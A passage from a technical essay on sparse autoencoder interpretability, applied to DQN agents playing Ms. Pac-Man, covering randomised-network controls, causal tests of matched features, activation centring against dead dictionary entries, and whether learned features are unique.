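Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary. Another control is to train the autoencoder as usual but on a randomised network. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which features from random language models still received plausible automatic labels. By contrast, no feature from an untrained copy of the robot model OpenVLA kept its name under the stricter rule of Ahmed and colleagues. A study of a DQN needs both controls, and its judges shouldn't know which dictionary each feature came from.

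### Does a matching direction have the expected effect?

Similarity between directions is also a doubtful standard, even when the true features are known. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* tests it on a toy network that has 8 units for 32 properties and represents 22 of them well. For each of these 22, the experimenter found the dictionary entry with the most similar direction, then ablated it and steered with it (forced it to a fixed value). The test used two autoencoders, one with a good setting of $k=4$ and one with a deliberately poor setting of $k=13$.

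According to the abstract, "up to 77%" of the features that pass a similarity threshold of 0.90 are causally inert. But that figure comes from the poor dictionary, where 17 of the 22 closest matches never activated when their property was present alone. The paper names only one of the 17 as having passed the threshold. The results below do apply a threshold before counting.

| Dictionary | Similarity required | Matches counted | Entry never activates |
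|---|---|---|---|
| Poor setting, first run | None | 22 | 17 (77%) |
| Poor setting, repeat | 0.90 | 18 | 3 (17%) |
| Good setting, repeat | 0.90 | 22 | 2 (9%) |
| Published GPT-2 dictionary | 0.50 | 7 | 1 (14%) |

The GPT-2 row started with 83 concepts, but only seven had a close enough match, so the 14% is one of those seven. The smaller figures still matter because the two failures with the good setting had similarities above 0.999. In both cases the network represented two properties in exactly opposite directions, and the autoencoder used one entry for both. An entry's activation can't be negative, so it activated for only one of them. Someone monitoring the entry would therefore miss the second property completely, but steering with the entry by forcing it to a negative value still produced that property strongly and specifically.

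Exact opposites seem less likely among the ReLU units of a DQN, though a unit that is always on could rise above its average for one property and fall below it for another. This failure is easy to check for because the emulator records where the ball or ghost is. An experimenter can run the encoder on frames that contain the property and count how often the entry activates.

When a feature activates, its effect may depend on the context. Hoang and colleagues removed individual features from Gemma-2-2B, each in many texts, and compared the changes in the model's next-word scores. They used the autoencoder's reconstruction as the baseline instead of the original activations, so that reconstruction error wouldn't count as an effect of the feature. A feature's effects rarely followed one consistent pattern. Features tied to facts, such as a city's country, usually had several kinds of effects,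 while the effects of features tied to operations, such as copying, were widely scattered. That makes sense for copying, because the output depends on what the model copies.

On a DQN, this test would be informative only in layers before the last hidden one. A feature in one of these earlier layers for "chase the nearest edible ghost" could raise the value of "left" on one frame and "up" on the next. It would have a role in the computation but no fixed effect on the actions, as the stronger version of the distributed view predicts.

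A feature's effect can also have a different meaning from the inputs that activate it. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label the inputs and effects of features in Gemma-2-2B. Among features with reliable labels for both, the two meanings differed in 70.7% of cases. The paper's example is a feature that activates on words about cats and makes words like "cute" more likely. This difference isn't a defect in the feature, but a label based only on inputs leaves out the effect. In a DQN the two have to differ, since the inputs are things on the screen and the outputs are values of actions. The label "ghost nearby" describes only the input side of feature 748, while DuPlessie's account also covers its effect.

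### Why dictionary entries die

DuPlessie suggests that the number of live features may roughly indicate the true number of features that *Ms. Pac-Man* requires. However, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a cause of dead features that is unrelated to how many features a network has. They studied 454 layers from language, vision, protein and genomic models, but none from reinforcement learning networks.

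Write $\mu$ for the layer's average activations. Before training, the score of an entry with encoder weights $w_i$ is

$$w_i\cdot h=w_i\cdot\mu+w_i\cdot(h-\mu)$$

The first term is the same on every input, and only the second depends on what is on the screen. Suppose one unit always outputs about 1,000 and the others vary by about 1. That unit adds about −10 to the score of an entry that gives it a weight of −0.01, so the entry never activates. With a weight of +0.01, it adds about 10, and the entry activates on every input. Under TopK, an entry with a positive score can also die, because the same few entries always have the highest scores.

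Simon and colleagues measure the imbalance by $\gamma=\lVert\mu\rVert/\lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\sigma$ contains the standard deviation of each unit. For large $\gamma$, the predicted share of entries that are dead at the start is about

$$\Phi\!\left(t-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $C$ is 4.26 for a sample of 100,000 inputs, and $t$ depends on the share of entries that can be active. When 50 of 2,048 entries can be active, $t$ is 1.97. A $\gamma$ of 3 then gives 71% dead entries and a $\gamma$ of 4.5 gives 85%, which matches DuPlessie's range. The match is only suggestive, because nobody has published $\gamma$ for these DQNs and training can revive entries. In synthetic tests, revival took a few hundred thousand steps when $\gamma$ was low, but most entries were still dead after two million steps when $\gamma$ was 30 or above.

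A DQN layer could have a high $\gamma$ because ReLU outputs are never negative. The mean is 19 times the standard deviation for a unit that varies evenly between 5 and 6, but a tenth of the standard deviation for a unit that outputs 2 on 1% of frames and 0 otherwise. A layer with many steady outputs would therefore result in more dead entries than a layer of detectors that rarely activate, even if both represented the same number of properties.

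The remedy is to centre the activations by starting the autoencoder's offset $b$ at their average. In the protein model ESM3, this cut the share of entries dead at the start from 83% to almost none. After training, a centred dictionary of 2,048 entries captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts. Uncentred dictionaries captured 61 at the same size and 73 at four times the size. The protein model was the same each time, so the uncentred dictionaries' counts were a poor guide to what it contained.

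Centring failed in one of the models' representative layers, that of the genomic model Evo1, where 73% of entries were still dead at the start because four of 4,096 dimensions held 99% of the variance. Whitening, which rescales the activations to have equal variance in every direction, removed these deaths as well.

This suggests a direct test for *Ms. Pac-Man*. The first step is to compute $\gamma$ for all 24 DQNs and see whether it predicts the number of live features, which needs no new autoencoders. The second is to retrain the autoencoders with centred activations, using the same set of frames for every network, and count the live features again.

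| Result | Likely explanation of the original counts |
|---|---|
| Centring makes nearly all entries live in every network | Large average activations |
| Counts stay low after centring, but whitening raises them | Activity concentrated in a few dimensions |
| Counts stay low after both and still predict the score | Possibly the number of features the network uses |

The last result would support DuPlessie's suggestion only if the count also stayed the same in dictionaries of 1,024 and 4,096 entries. If the count rose with dictionary size, it couldn't be the number of features in the network. The GPT-2 results give some reason to expect a rise, since larger dictionaries there continued to include features missing from smaller ones.

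### Useful without being unique

Defenders of learned features can accept most of these findings and still argue that a description can be useful and causally accurate without being the only one. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, and Paulo and Belrose call the features a pragmatically useful way to divide up the activations. This argument is sound for someone who only wants to correct one bad habit. If removing a direction makes a *Ms. Pac-Man* agent stop returning to an empty corner, it does so even if no other autoencoder finds that direction.

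But anyone who accepts this reply can no longer say how many features a network has, or conclude from a missing feature that the network lacks an ability. If a dictionary has no entry for "dangerous ghost on the left", a dictionary from another random start might have one. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that listing every feature would let researchers verify that a model never lies, but a list that changes with the random start can't support that guarantee. It is also harder to compare networks, because the features found in two DQNs can differ simply because their autoencoders do.

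Defenders could still make a stronger claim for features that reappear across random starts, dictionary sizes and reasonable values of $k$, and that have the expected effect when removed. The stable features in GPT-2 are promising candidates because they carry most of what the model uses. Stability isn't enough by itself, since single neurons are perfectly stable and a wrong setting can produce the same mixtures every time. Under this defence, the remaining features can have a causal role, but they can't be parts that a correct explanation must name, because an explanation using another dictionary's features, or neurons, might predict the agent's play equally well.
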